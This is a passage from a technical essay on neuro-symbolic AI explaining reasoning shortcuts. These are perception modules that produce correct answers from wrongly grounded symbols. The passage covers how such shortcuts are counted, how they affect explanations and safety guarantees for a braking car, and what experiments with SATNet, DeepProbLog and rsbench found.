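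Two researchers based these ratings on their own judgement of how the systems are built, and a test with readers might rank the systems differently. Stan and colleagues found that studies with human subjects are scarce. Some of the ratings also seem too harsh. Deep symbolic regression uses a network to propose a mathematical formula that fits a set of data, and Zhang and Sheng put it in the medium-low group because the network's workings are hidden. But anyone can test the formula against the data without knowing how the network found it. By contrast, the rule layer can't test a symbol such as "red light", which is a claim about one particular image, because it has no other access to that image.

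The survey is therefore good evidence that readable rules seldom make a whole system readable, but weaker evidence about how much people understand of any given system. Researchers' practice also suggests that readable rules don't explain the whole system. Stan and colleagues report that when a network turns raw input into symbols for a separate reasoner, the reasoning trace serves as the explanation, and researchers often add a separate explanation for the perception module.

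### How errors add up

A module can be quite accurate on each symbol and still produce many traces with something false in them. Suppose a rule layer uses ten symbols, the module gets each of them right 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent. The probability that all ten are right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

so four traces in ten contain at least one false symbol. With thirty symbols, only 21 per cent of traces would be wholly right. For 95 per cent of ten-symbol traces to be wholly right, the module would need to be right about each symbol 99.5 per cent of the time.

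Real errors are seldom independent, because fog or a dirty lens affects several symbols at once. If each trace uses ten symbols, and each symbol is wrong in 5 per cent of images, the share of wholly correct traces can range from 50 per cent, if no two errors fall in the same image, to 95 per cent, if all the errors fall in the same images. The accuracy of each symbol is not enough to work out where in this range the share lies.

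Symbol errors make the trace wrong much more often than they make the answer wrong. Suppose the ten symbols stand for ten hazards, any of which requires the car to stop, and a scene contains exactly one of them. If each symbol has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the car fails to stop only when the module misses that hazard and raises no false alarm about the other nine. The probability of this is 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 0.03. The car therefore stops in 97 per cent of such scenes, but every symbol is correct in only 60 per cent. In the other 37 per cent, the car is right to stop but its trace contains something false.

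Most of those flawed traces would still be somewhat useful. In 35 of the 37 per cent, the trace includes the real hazard alongside one or more imaginary ones. Only about 2 per cent contain nothing but imaginary hazards, as in the case of the woman and the green light. Random errors of this size would rarely give the engineer an entirely false reason. Training on answers alone can cause a more serious problem. The module can learn to activate "red light" for pedestrians, and it will then give her a false reason every time somebody crosses under a green light.

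### The same condition on safety guarantees

People also build explicit rules into these systems to prove things about them, and the proofs depend on grounding as the explanations do. A shield, for example, is software that checks each action a system proposes against a formal rule and blocks any action that breaks it. A shield for the car could block "go" whenever "pedestrian" is true. Unlike a penalty during training, which a network can trade off against other goals, a shield acts on every decision.

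Marra and colleagues recommend shields, but note that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment. If the module misses one pedestrian in twenty, the shield doesn't act in those cases. The engineer can still promise that the car never drives on when "pedestrian" is true, but she can promise only that it drives on at no more than one in twenty actual pedestrians. Marra and colleagues suggest probabilistic guarantees for such situations, or guarantees that hold only under stated operating conditions.

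Formal verification has the same weakness, but it is harder to see. Engineers write down a property the system must have, such as that a car always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. They translate the system into a logical formula, and a program checks whether the formula permits a violation. The property needs a formal definition of "pedestrian", and since nobody can define one in pixels, the engineers use a trained detector, which may come from another company. Marconato and colleagues observe that an error in the detector changes the meaning of the property. If the detector doesn't respond to people in wheelchairs, the engineers have proved that the car stops for everyone except people in wheelchairs. The mathematics is correct, but a certificate that contained the word "pedestrian" would mislead anyone who relied on it.

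A rule trace can be misleading as well as incomplete. Marconato and colleagues imagine an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency but must stop for pedestrians. They pair this rule with a perception module that learned, in an ordinary car, to represent pedestrians as red lights. Someone steps into the road, the module outputs "red light" and no pedestrian, and the ambulance drives on. The rule layer has applied its rule correctly, and a proof that the ambulance never drives on when the module outputs "pedestrian" would still hold.

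A guarantee depends on grounding only when it is about something the system has to perceive. Some rules concern only the output, such as the rule that no crab is both blue and orange. A system that enforces this rule on its outputs will never give a crab both labels, however poorly it recognizes crabs. Marra and colleagues describe designing proteins under limits on how many of each amino acid the chain may contain. The output is the chain itself, written as a sequence of symbols, so anyone can check the limit by counting.

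### Why readers trust the names

A warning from the time of purely symbolic programs suggests why people overlook this condition. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised his fellow AI researchers for using "wishful mnemonics", a habit he admitted to sharing. Ireson-Paine's appreciation of the paper, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, describes these as names for what programmers would like their program to do, used for what it actually does. A programmer calls a procedure "UNDERSTAND", and he and his readers soon believe that it understands.

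In logic programming, it is reasonable to assume that a symbol's name matches its meaning, because a programmer who writes a rule about pedestrians by hand usually writes the facts about pedestrians too, and uses the word in the same sense in both. Marconato and colleagues think this is why researchers and users assume that names and meanings match by construction in hybrid systems too, where the programmer writes only the rule and the network supplies the facts. In their example, a program adds two digits, with ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right. A network trained on the sums may use the first ten symbols for the right digit and the others for the left. Every sum is still correct, because order makes no difference in addition, but a programmer who looks up the left digit gets the value of the digit on the right.

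A sceptic in 1976 could open the program and read the code behind "UNDERSTAND". Behind "red light" there are only weights, so most readers have only the name to go on. The rule needs that name because traffic law is about red lights and pedestrians, and a lawyer can check the car's rule against the law only if the rule contains those words. But when the same words appear in a trace, they look like a report of what the camera recorded, although the programmer chose them to express what the symbol is supposed to mean.

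According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics*, McDermott's test for a wishful name was to replace it with a meaningless one such as "G0034" and see whether the claim about the program still convinced anyone. If the engineer does this with her trace, it will read that the car stopped because G0034 was true. She will want to know what makes G0034 true before she accepts that as an explanation.

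## Why can a system give right answers with wrong symbols?

A car must stop for both pedestrians and red lights, so a perception module that reports every pedestrian as a red light still leads to the right answer on every image. Training on the labels "stop" and "go" therefore never corrects it. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes such modules mathematically and gives a way to count how many of them a task permits.

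### A map from true symbols to reported ones

The rule's symbols can describe four road situations. If the module treats all images of the same situation alike, a map can describe its behavior without any pixels or weights. The map assigns to each true combination of symbol values the combination that the module reports. A correct module's map is the identity, which returns every combination unchanged. The table below compares it with two wrong maps.

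| True situation | Correct module | Pedestrians reported as red lights | Names exchanged | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | neither | neither | go |
| red light only | red light | red light | pedestrian | stop |
| pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | red light | stop |
| both | both | red light | both | stop |

Let g stand for a true combination, α(g) for the combination the module reports, and β for the rule layer, so that β(g) is the answer that follows from g. In the definition that Marconato and colleagues give in their 2026 overview, α is a reasoning shortcut if it is not the identity, if the network is able to learn it, and if

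$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data.}$$

Both wrong modules in the table satisfy the equation. The one that labels pedestrians as red lights is more troubling, because its "red light" symbol is true exactly when the car should stop. The network computes the answer and encodes it in that symbol, and the rule layer only copies it. An engineer would still see a trace with a premise, a rule and a conclusion.

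The equation covers only combinations that occur in the training data, while the condition that α is not the identity covers all combinations. A module can therefore count as a shortcut without making any mistakes in training. Suppose no training image shows a pedestrian crossing at a red light. A module could read the other three situations correctly but read "both" as "neither", and the car would drive on the first time a pedestrian crossed at a red light. Here the answer is wrong as well as the symbols, so a test that included this situation could expose the fault.

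### Why more images of the same kind do not help

On an image of a woman crossing at a green light, a correct module gives "stop" a probability of 1, but so does a module that wrongly assigns a probability of 1 to a red light and detects no pedestrian. Both have a loss of zero on this image and will on every similar one.

People ordinarily train a classifier directly on the names of things, so one that confuses horses with mules eventually gets a picture whose label contradicts it. The braking car never gets such a picture, because pedestrians and red lights have the same label. Marconato and colleagues state that, in general, if the rules give the same answer for several combinations of symbols and the network can represent any function, more than one perception module fits the answers perfectly, even with unlimited data, no labelling errors and correct rules.

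In a more familiar kind of machine learning shortcut, a network relies on something that merely accompanies what it should recognise, such as a watermark or the background of a photograph. More varied data can fix that. If the module uses a red shop sign as its cue for a red light, training it on a picture of the sign beside a green light, labelled "go", will penalise the mistake. But no picture of a pedestrian will penalise a module that reports pedestrians as red lights, at least while the rule stays the same.

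The result shows only that a network can give right answers with wrong symbols. It might still learn the intended symbols, because they are easier to pick out or because it happened to start near them, and only experiments can establish how often this happens.

### Counting the shortcuts

To count the shortcuts in a task, one goes through all the maps that the network could learn, keeps those that preserve every answer, and subtracts the intended one:

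$$N = \sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}[\,\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\,] - 1$$

The bracket again counts as 1 or 0. For the car, each of the four true combinations could in principle go to any of four reported ones, which makes 4⁴ = 256 maps. "Neither" is the only combination that leads to "go", so it must go to itself. Each of the other three can go to any of the three combinations that lead to "stop". If all four situations occur in training and nothing limits the network, the number of maps that fit is

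$$1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27,$$

and 26 of them are shortcuts. The same reasoning gives a general formula. If n combinations lead to an answer, they contribute a factor of nⁿ, and one multiplies the factors for all the answers.

A single shortcut is enough to make a task ambiguous, so the count is safe only at zero. (The 2026 overview puts the threshold at one. That would suit the formula of 2023, which included the intended map in its total, but the newer formula has already subtracted it.)

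The number of shortcuts grows quickly as hazards are added. If the car must also stop for stop signs, seven combinations lead to "stop", and 7⁷ = 823,543 maps fit. With a fourth hazard the number is 15¹⁵, or about 4 × 10¹⁷. Marconato and colleagues counted the maps for BDD-OIA, the driving dataset the running example comes from. In the part of the rules that covers moving forward and stopping, 280 combinations lead to "stop" and seven lead to "move forward", so 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ maps fit, a number with 692 digits.

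These numbers measure how many maps fit the labels. Training doesn't pick among those maps at random, so having 26 wrong maps and one right one doesn't mean that 96 per cent of trained cars would have wrong symbols.

All 27 maps label the empty road correctly. If the car answers every training image correctly, its trace for "go", with no red light and no pedestrian, is therefore true for every situation in the data, whichever map it has learned. Only the trace for "stop" is in doubt, so an engineer would have to be more suspicious of the car's explanations for braking than of its explanations for driving on.

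The 26 shortcuts also differ in how much information they lose. In five of them, the four situations still lead to four different reports, so someone who knew the map could translate the reports back. Swapping the names of the two symbols repairs one of the five. The other four need more complicated names. For example, one has a correct "red light" symbol, but its "pedestrian" symbol is true when there is a pedestrian or a red light but not both. The remaining 21 merge at least two situations into one report, and no renaming can recover the distinction the module has discarded.

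The count assumes, for simplicity, that every image determines the true value of every symbol, which excludes fog and half-hidden pedestrians, and that every combination of symbol values leads to exactly one answer. It also includes only maps that give one definite report per situation, whereas real modules output probabilities and can mix reports. For example, a module that gives "red light" a probability of 1 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 on every "stop" image still makes "stop" certain. Any other probability between 0 and 1 would work in place of 0.5, so there are infinitely many shortcuts of this kind.

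Not every mixture works. If a module mixes "red light only" and "pedestrian only" equally and treats the two symbols as independent, it gives each symbol a probability of 0.5. The rules then give "stop" a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Because this is below 1, training pushes the module away from the mixture. For systems that compute with probabilities, such as DeepProbLog, Marconato and colleagues proved that under their assumptions every mixed shortcut is a blend of definite maps that fit, so a count of zero definite shortcuts also rules out mixed ones. According to the 2026 overview, Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) extended this to any method whose confidence falls when its symbols are split between combinations with different answers.

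### Rules, data, training objective and network design

Each part of the counting formula corresponds to something a developer decides, and Marconato and colleagues derive four causes of shortcuts from it.

The rules matter most, because they determine how many combinations share an answer. Suppose the system had to output 2 × "red light" + "pedestrian", counting true as 1 and false as 0. The four situations would have the answers 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a module could get them all right only by reading both symbols correctly. For the car, this would amount to labels that record both that the driver stopped and why. With the same symbols and images, the number of incorrect ways to read the situations that still give every right answer would drop from 26 to zero.

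The *exclusive-or* rule allows more shortcuts. Its answer is "yes" when exactly one of two things is true, like a staircase lamp that is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. Two combinations lead to each answer, so 2² × 2² = 16 maps fit, and 15 of them are shortcuts. In one of the 15, the module always reports the first switch as down, and reports the second as up when the lamp is on and down when it is off. The module has solved the exclusive-or itself, much as the car's module solved the braking problem, and the rule layer repeats the result. Even photographs of every possible combination of switch positions would not rule out any of the 15 shortcuts.

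*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries, which are changes to the symbols that don't affect whether the rules are satisfied. In the braking rule, a system can swap "red light" and "pedestrian". In one of the paper's examples, an addition task with four digits, a system can swap 1 and 2 without violating any constraint.

The second cause is the coverage of the training data. Suppose a network reads pictures of single digits, one picture at a time, and learns only from sums. The training set has pictures of a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and of a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The intended reading fits, but so does this one:

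| Picture of | Network reads |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 |

The network correctly computes 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 different readings of the four digits would give the correct totals. A thousand more handwritten copies of the same two sums would not rule out any of them.

Adding two sums to the training set rules out every reading except the intended one. The first is two pictures of a 5 with the label 10. The network then has to read a 5 as 5, so it also has to read a 4 as 4 to get the 9 right. This leaves six readings, which differ only on 2 and 3. The second sum, a picture of a 5 and a picture of a 3 with the label 8, fixes the 3 and therefore the 2. These sums help because they combine the digits in new ways, not because they add more pictures.

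According to the 2026 overview, Takemura and colleagues (2026) found that the symbols are safe only if every simple swap, such as 4 for 5, breaks some sum, but that passing this test does not guarantee they are safe. For example, if the developer adds 5 + 3 = 8 to the two original sums but leaves out 5 + 5 = 10, six readings fit. No exchange of two digit values turns any of these readings into another. One of them reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 2 and 7.

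Poor coverage also increases the number of maps that fit in the car example. If no training image shows a pedestrian at a red light, the module may report anything in that situation. The number of maps then rises from 27 to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36, and in nine of these the module reports an empty road there.

The third cause is the training objective. The loss depends only on the answer, so a map that discards half of the image's content scores as well as one that keeps it. In the digit task with only two sums, the network could read both the 2 and the 5 as a 4, the 3 as a 1, and the 4 as a 5. This reading would fail if the developer also required a second network to redraw each picture from the symbol and a description of the handwriting, because a "4" could stand for either a 2 or a 5. For the car, this requirement would exclude the 21 maps that merge situations but leave the five that keep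 them apart, including the one that swaps "red light" and "pedestrian".

The last cause is the design of the network. The count of 27 is for a module that receives the whole image and can make any symbol depend on anything in it. Suppose one camera covers only the traffic light and supplies "red light", while another covers only the road and supplies "pedestrian". The first symbol can't depend on whether there is a pedestrian, and the second can't depend on the light. If the light is green and the road is empty, both symbols must be false. If the light then turns red, "red light" must become true, because the road hasn't changed and the answer must be "stop". The same reasoning applies to "pedestrian", so no shortcuts remain.

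| Rule, with all combinations in the data | What the network reads | Maps that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if red light or pedestrian | everything together | 27 | 26 |
| Stop if red light or pedestrian | each symbol's input separately | 1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or of two switches | everything together | 16 | 15 |
| Exclusive-or of two switches | each switch separately | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of two digits | both pictures together | about 5 × 10⁷⁸ | about 5 × 10⁷⁸ |
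| Sum of two digits | each picture separately, with one network | 1 | 0 |

The remaining shortcut for the two switches reads "up" as "down" and "down" as "up". It still gives the right answers because swapping both readings doesn't change whether exactly one switch is up. With three switches and a lamp that is on when an odd number of them are up, swapping all three readings would give the wrong answer every time. A single network that reads each switch separately then has no shortcut left.

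In the sums task, a network that sees both pictures together could use the symbols for the left digit to represent the right one, or do the addition itself and report any pair with the correct total. If the same network reads each picture separately and every pair occurs in training, a perfect score on sums does imply correct digits, because two pictures of the same digit must add up to twice that digit. This partly vindicates the digit experiments that made hybrid systems popular. Dashcam images are harder to separate because the traffic light and the pedestrian appear in the same picture, often in places nobody can specify beforehand.

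### How wrong can the symbols be?

Counting applies only to modules that answer perfectly. Other researchers have studied how answer errors relate to symbol errors more generally. Their results, as Marconato and colleagues restate them, appear to conflict because they rest on different assumptions.

Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how much the rules reveal as the average number of combinations that a label excludes. In the car, "go" excludes three of the four combinations and "stop" excludes one, so the average is two if half the images have each label. The maximum is three, which would mean that only one combination could produce each answer. Whenever the average is below the maximum and the network can represent any function, some module has no answer error but an arbitrarily large symbol error.

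An error "as large as one likes" is less serious than it sounds because of how error is measured. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the module gives to the true combination. A probability of 0.01 counts as an error of 4.6, and the error grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A module that confidently reports a red light whenever somebody crosses at green reaches that extreme, even if it reads every other situation perfectly. The theorem establishes that such a module exists but does not show whether training will find it.

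Wang and colleagues (2023) obtained a guarantee by restricting the network. They assumed that the input consists of k separate pieces, such as k pictures of digits, and that one classifier reads each piece by itself. They also required a certain kind of rule. If all k pieces show the same value, the answer must reveal which value it is. Addition meets this requirement, because two 3s make 6 and no other pair of equal digits does. Exclusive-or doesn't, because two switches give the same answer whether they are both up or both down. When the requirement holds and the answer error is small,

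$$\text{symbol error} \le \text{constant} \times (\text{answer error})^{1/k},$$

where both errors are now shares of wrong predictions. When it fails, every symbol can be wrong while every answer is right, as with the upside-down switches.

The root appears in the bound because misread pictures can still give the right sum. Suppose the classifier reads a 3 as a 5 in a share p of cases. If it misreads one picture in a pair, an error in the other might cancel it out. If it reads both pictures in a pair of 3s as 5s, the sum is 10, which is certainly wrong, but this happens in only a share p² of such pairs. A small answer error can therefore accompany a much larger symbol error. Ignoring the constant, an answer error of 1 per cent limits the symbol error to 10 per cent for two pictures and to about 32 per cent for four. To halve the symbol error, a developer needs roughly four times as many training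 examples with two pictures and sixteen times as many with four.

The argument also requires the data to include pairs of equal digits. The training set with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 had none, and it left 60 possible readings even though the rule was addition and the network read each picture separately. The guarantee is valuable, but it applies more to tasks like adding digits than to tasks like interpreting road scenes.

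He and Li (2025) gave the condition that fits the digit example best. They treat every labelled example as an equation whose unknowns are the readings, such as

reading of 4 + reading of 5 = 9,

and ask how many solutions the whole set of equations has. The network can learn the symbols from answers if and only if there is exactly one. If there are several, the symbol error that remains after unlimited training depends on how much the solutions disagree. After the developer added 5 + 5 = 10, for example, all six solutions agreed about 4 and 5 and differed about 2 and 3. She could have relied on the network's 4s and 5s at that stage, but not on its 2s and 3s.

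### When somebody changes the rules

A shortcut does no harm if the only goal is right answers on the same task. Marconato and colleagues make this point, and add that the answers will still obey the rules. But hybrid systems are attractive partly because people can keep the trained network and edit the rules, and wrong symbols start to produce wrong answers when the rules change.

This happened with the ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency. It drove on when somebody stepped into the road, even though its perception module had made no mistakes when used in the braking car.

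The 27 maps give a rough idea of the risk developers take when they reuse a module like this. In an emergency, only the "pedestrian" symbol matters. With 15 of the maps, the ambulance would drive at a pedestrian in at least one situation. With another eight, it would always stop for pedestrians but would also stop at a red light when the road was clear, because the module reports a pedestrian there. Only four maps would give the right answer every time. One is the intended map, and the other three are shortcuts that confuse "pedestrian only" with "both". Those three would go unnoticed until a rule depended on that difference.

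All 27 modules would have had the same perfect record in the car, so the developers could not use that record to tell the four that suit the ambulance from the 15 that could kill someone.

The original car can have a similar problem if its developers add rules and keep training it. Marconato and colleagues imagine the developers adding a "stop sign" symbol and requiring the car to stop for stop signs as well. A module whose "red light" symbol already responds to pedestrians may come to treat stop signs and red lights as the same thing. Its answers would still be correct, since pedestrians, red lights and stop signs are all reasons to stop, but the third symbol would not make the trace any more informative.

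## What have experiments found about the symbols in trained systems?

Counting the maps that fit a set of labels does not predict which one a network will learn, so researchers train a system on answers and then compare its symbols with true values withheld from training. When other researchers examined the code of one well-known system that had appeared to learn its symbols without help, they found that it had received help.

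### SATNet and the leaked digits

SATNet, which Po-Wei Wang and colleagues presented in 2019, is a neural network layer that learns logical rules from examples. It is based on MAXSAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that as many clauses as possible hold. A clause for Sudoku might be "this cell is not a 7 or the next cell is not a 7". During training, SATNet adjusts its clauses as a network adjusts its weights until it completes the puzzles correctly, so nobody has to write the clauses by hand.

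With the digits supplied as symbols, SATNet completed 98.3 per cent of 1,000 test puzzles after training on 9,000. Wang and colleagues then replaced the symbols with pictures of handwritten digits and put a perception module in front, and the system still completed 63.2 per cent. A puzzle shows about 36 digits on average. Even a classifier that is right 99.2 per cent of the time would read all of them correctly in only

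$$0.992^{36.2} \approx 0.75$$

of puzzles. Next to that figure, 63.2 per cent looked very good, and it seemed that the network had learned to read digits just by seeing solved puzzles.

In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020) found that SATNet had effectively been trained with labels for the pictured digits. During training, the software compared SATNet's completed grid with the solution in all 81 cells, including those already filled in by the puzzle. This is harmless when the input is symbols, because SATNet copies the given cells unchanged and they always match the solution. When the input is pictures, SATNet copies the perception module's reading of them, so if the module reads a 7 as a 1, the comparison provides the correct label.

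When Chang and colleagues left the given cells out of the comparison, SATNet solved none of the picture puzzles in any of ten runs, and its perception module never classified digits better than chance. Results on puzzles with symbols as input did not change. Even when the given cells were included and leaked the digit labels, eight of ten runs failed completely. In the other two, the module learned to classify digits before SATNet solved any puzzles.

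In another, much easier task, the perception module assigns a picture of a digit to one of ten symbols, and SATNet learns which of ten outputs goes with each symbol. When both parts learned at the highest of three learning rates, nine of ten runs did no better than chance, and average accuracy was 20 per cent. When both learned at one of the two lower rates, no run failed, but average accuracy was only 72 to 75 per cent. Keeping SATNet at the highest rate and slowing the perception module a hundredfold raised the average to 96 per cent, and further adjustments raised it to 99. A plain network without SATNet reached 72 per cent. So SATNet can learn useful symbols from answers, but its accuracy depends heavily on the settings. Even 99 per cent accuracy does not show that each symbol stands for the intended digit, because the answers would be just as accurate if the symbols stood for the digits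 in a scrambled order.

The braking car's labels don't settle what its symbols mean, but SATNet's failure on Sudoku is different, because a person who knows the rules could work out the digits from the labels. If the blank cells in a row are labelled 1, 2, 5, 7 and 9, the four pictures in that row must show 3, 4, 6 and 8, and other rows would narrow this down further. SATNet had to learn the rules and the digits at the same time, and each was of little use without the other.

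Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, avoided this problem by sorting the pictures first. A network called InfoGAN divided them into nine groups by appearance, without any labels, and put about 96 per cent of them in the right group. This didn't identify which numeral each group represented. To find the numeral for each group, the researchers trained the rule layer and looked for the pairing of groups and numerals that best matched the labels of the blank cells. They then kept that pairing and trained both parts of the system together.

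| System | Cells with labels in training | Puzzles solved | Given digits read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SATNet | all | 66.5% | 99.0% |
| Original SATNet | blank cells only | 0% | 11.6% |
| SATNet with grouping first | blank cells only | 64.8% | 98.9% |

Topan and colleagues made these measurements themselves. They had also corrected a programming error and changed how the software handled the given cells, which stopped most runs with the leak from failing.

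The repair produces correct symbols without symbol supervision, but it depends on the pictures falling into the right groups by themselves. The method broke down when grouping accuracy was below about 88 per cent, and four of ten InfoGAN runs were not accurate enough. Topan (2022), in *On Symbol Grounding in Machine Learning*, illustrates the difficulty with a Sudoku that uses pictures of animals instead of digits. A player who did not know the categories could group the animals by species, by colour or by the direction they face. Handwritten digits differ most obviously in shape, which happens to be what matters in Sudoku. Dashcam images, however, could fall into groups by weather or time of day long before they separated by whether someone was crossing the road.

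### Right sums from wrong digits

Marconato and colleagues list the work on SATNet among the early observations of reasoning shortcuts. That classification is a little loose, because by their definition a shortcut gives right answers, and SATNet gave no right answers without the leak. The experiments in their 2023 paper are much closer to the case of the braking car. They tested DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, but not abductive learning.

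In one task, systems learned to add two handwritten digits. The training data included every possible pair, and the perception module received both pictures together. For each method, the researchers trained systems until 30 of them fitted the answers almost perfectly, and then checked the symbols. They found shortcuts in 97 per cent of the DeepProbLog systems, 83 per cent of those with the semantic loss and all of the Logic Tensor Networks.

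Another task shows that poor perception did not cause the wrong symbols. The system had to determine whether an odd number of three bits were 1. The network received the true bits as input, so it could have passed them on unchanged. But with all three methods, every system that did the task near-perfectly learned wrong symbols.

The researchers then changed the modules to handle each digit or bit separately. The share of systems with shortcuts fell to zero in both tasks and for all three methods, as expected from the count of shortcuts for separate inputs. This is good evidence that training on answers alone can be enough to avoid shortcuts when the inputs can be separated this cleanly and the data cover every combination.

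Having modules handle each picture separately is not enough when the data have gaps. In the next task, which kept this design, training included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. An even pair and an odd pair can have the same total, as 4 + 8 and 3 + 9 do, so a module can swap even digits for odd ones and still get every sum right. Another task had only three pairs of pictures, and the system learned to predict their sum, their product or both.

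The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100. For a digit such as 3, the score combines the share of reported 3s that really are 3s with the share of real 3s that the module reports as 3s. The symbol score is the average over the digits, and the answer score is the average over the possible answers. Each cell gives the answer score first, then the symbol score.

| Task | Labels in training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
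|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pairs of digits | sum | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| 3 pairs of digits | sum | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| 3 pairs of digits | product | 100 / 37.6 | 100 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| 3 pairs of digits | sum and product | 100 / 99.8 | 100 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |
| Driving images | permitted actions | 71.4 / 39.4 | not tested | not tested |

A module that guessed digits at random would score about 10 on symbols, so scores near zero suggest that the module is using a consistent but wrong code rather than guessing. The semantic loss has the highest answer scores on sums partly because it has a separate network output for the answer, so its answers do not depend on its symbols.

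A moderately good average can also hide a symbol that the system always gets wrong. With products alone, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks scored 76 and 78 on symbols, even though one of the digits in the task was never right. An engineer who saw only the average might expect errors to be spread over all the digits, when she could trust some of the symbols but not that one.

Training on sums and products together gave nearly perfect symbols with all three methods, and nobody had labelled a single digit. The reason is simple arithmetic. If two digits add up to 5, they may be 0 and 5, 1 and 4, or 2 and 3. If their product is 6, they may be 1 and 6 or 2 and 3. Only 2 and 3 satisfy both. In general, two numbers with the sum s and the product p are the two solutions of

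$$t^2 - st + p = 0,$$

so the two answers together determine the digits except for their order. The game with a coin and two urns that DeepProbLog learned from wins and losses is another success of this sort. But many real tasks have no convenient second answer to train on, and a car that learns when to stop does not also learn the product of its reasons.

Marconato and colleagues chose the training settings for these tasks by how well the systems predicted answers, which they describe as common practice in the field. A developer who does this cannot tell whether another setting would have produced better symbols but slightly worse answers.

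### Symbols in real driving scenes

The digit tasks are artificial, so the last row of the table matters more for the argument about explanation. The full version of BDD-OIA has 21 yes-or-no symbols, such as whether there is an obstacle, and four actions: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. Marconato and colleagues used only DeepProbLog here because it is the only one of the three methods that guarantees the actions obey the safety rules. When trained on actions alone, DeepProbLog averaged 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on symbols over ten runs.

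Shortcuts explain only part of the gap between 39.4 and 100. When the researchers trained the perception module directly on people's labels for the symbols and only then added the rules, it scored 60.3, so something like 60 is a more realistic target for this network and these images. Some of the labels were also bad. For many images in which the right answer was a left turn, the annotators had marked the symbols that justify a left turn as absent, so the module may lose points for correctly detecting those symbols.

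That still leaves a gap of about 21 points between the two ways of training, and the pattern of errors looks like shortcuts. For certain actions, the module produced the same combination of symbols in every situation where the action was correct. Renaming symbols cannot repair a map that merges situations in this way. An engineer who read ten traces for such an action would find the same reasons in all ten, whatever had been on the road.

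The module with better symbols made worse driving decisions, scoring 64.8 against 71.4. Anyone who compared the two systems by those scores would choose the one with less reliable explanations, which might be sensible if only the decisions mattered.

### How common are wrong symbols?

In response to results like these, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) built a shared set of tests called rsbench, which they introduced in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. It provides adaptable tasks that permit shortcuts, measures of symbol quality, and a formal procedure for checking whether a task permits shortcuts before anyone trains a system on it. The researchers conclude that getting good symbols is "a far-from-solved problem" for both hybrid and purely neural systems, which implies that replacing the rules with another network would not solve the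 problem.

A benchmark like this is useful for comparing methods, but it provides little evidence of how common shortcuts are, because its designers picked tasks in which shortcuts are possible. The same is true of the 16 pairs of digits. For the tasks with complete data, the researchers also counted shortcuts only among systems that fitted the answers almost perfectly, so the 97 per cent for DeepProbLog is not the share among all systems that could be trained.

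The benchmarks also simplify the problem, because in every rsbench task, as Marconato and colleagues note, the true symbols contain everything needed to work out the answer. Human drivers also brake for reasons that no list of symbols includes, such as a strange noise from the engine. A perception module trained on their decisions would have to fit these stops using the symbols it has. That might produce kinds of wrong symbols that the benchmarks leave out, or it might disrupt the neat codes that shortcuts rely on. It is hard to guess which effect would be larger.

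In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues cite nine studies, including the reassessment of SATNet, in which hybrid systems learned shortcuts under standard training conditions. They infer that shortcuts occur naturally in benchmarks, but concede that their frequency in real applications is hard to estimate. Measuring it would require symbol labels for a sample of the inputs that deployed systems receive.

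The experiments are therefore strong evidence against inferring that a system's symbols are correct because its answers are. They also show that the problem is more than a mathematical possibility, since ordinary training repeatedly produced shortcuts and the driving data were not made up to demonstrate it. They cannot show that most hybrid systems in use have wrong symbols.

### Do correct symbols carry over to new combinations?

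People also hope that a system with correct symbols will handle new situations. The braking car's rule layer will, because its rule covers all four combinations. If the module correctly detects a pedestrian and a red light together for the first time, the rule will still give "stop". The module may fail on the new combination, but then the symbols are not correct. Systems that have to learn how to reason, such as SATNet, are not guaranteed to handle new combinations even when their symbols are correct.

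Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, tested this with small synthetic images of number puzzles such as Sudoku. They compared two systems based on Logic Tensor Networks. The simpler one goes from the picture to the completed grid in a single step. The other, which they call the Iterative Logic Tensor Network, keeps a list of probabilities for each cell. It shifts these slightly so that they satisfy the rules better, commits to likely values, and repeats the process until a small network signals that it can stop. Its training compares the grid with the solution after every step. Both systems read about 95 per cent of the digits from training correctly, yet they did very differently on puzzles of a new kind:

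| Puzzles in training | Puzzles in the test | Single step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clues from 0 to 4 | Clues from 5 to 9 | 8% | 62% |
| Only the rule against repeated digits | Arithmetic rules as well | 22% | 52% |
| Easier puzzles | Hard puzzles that need long chains of reasoning | 4% | 36% |

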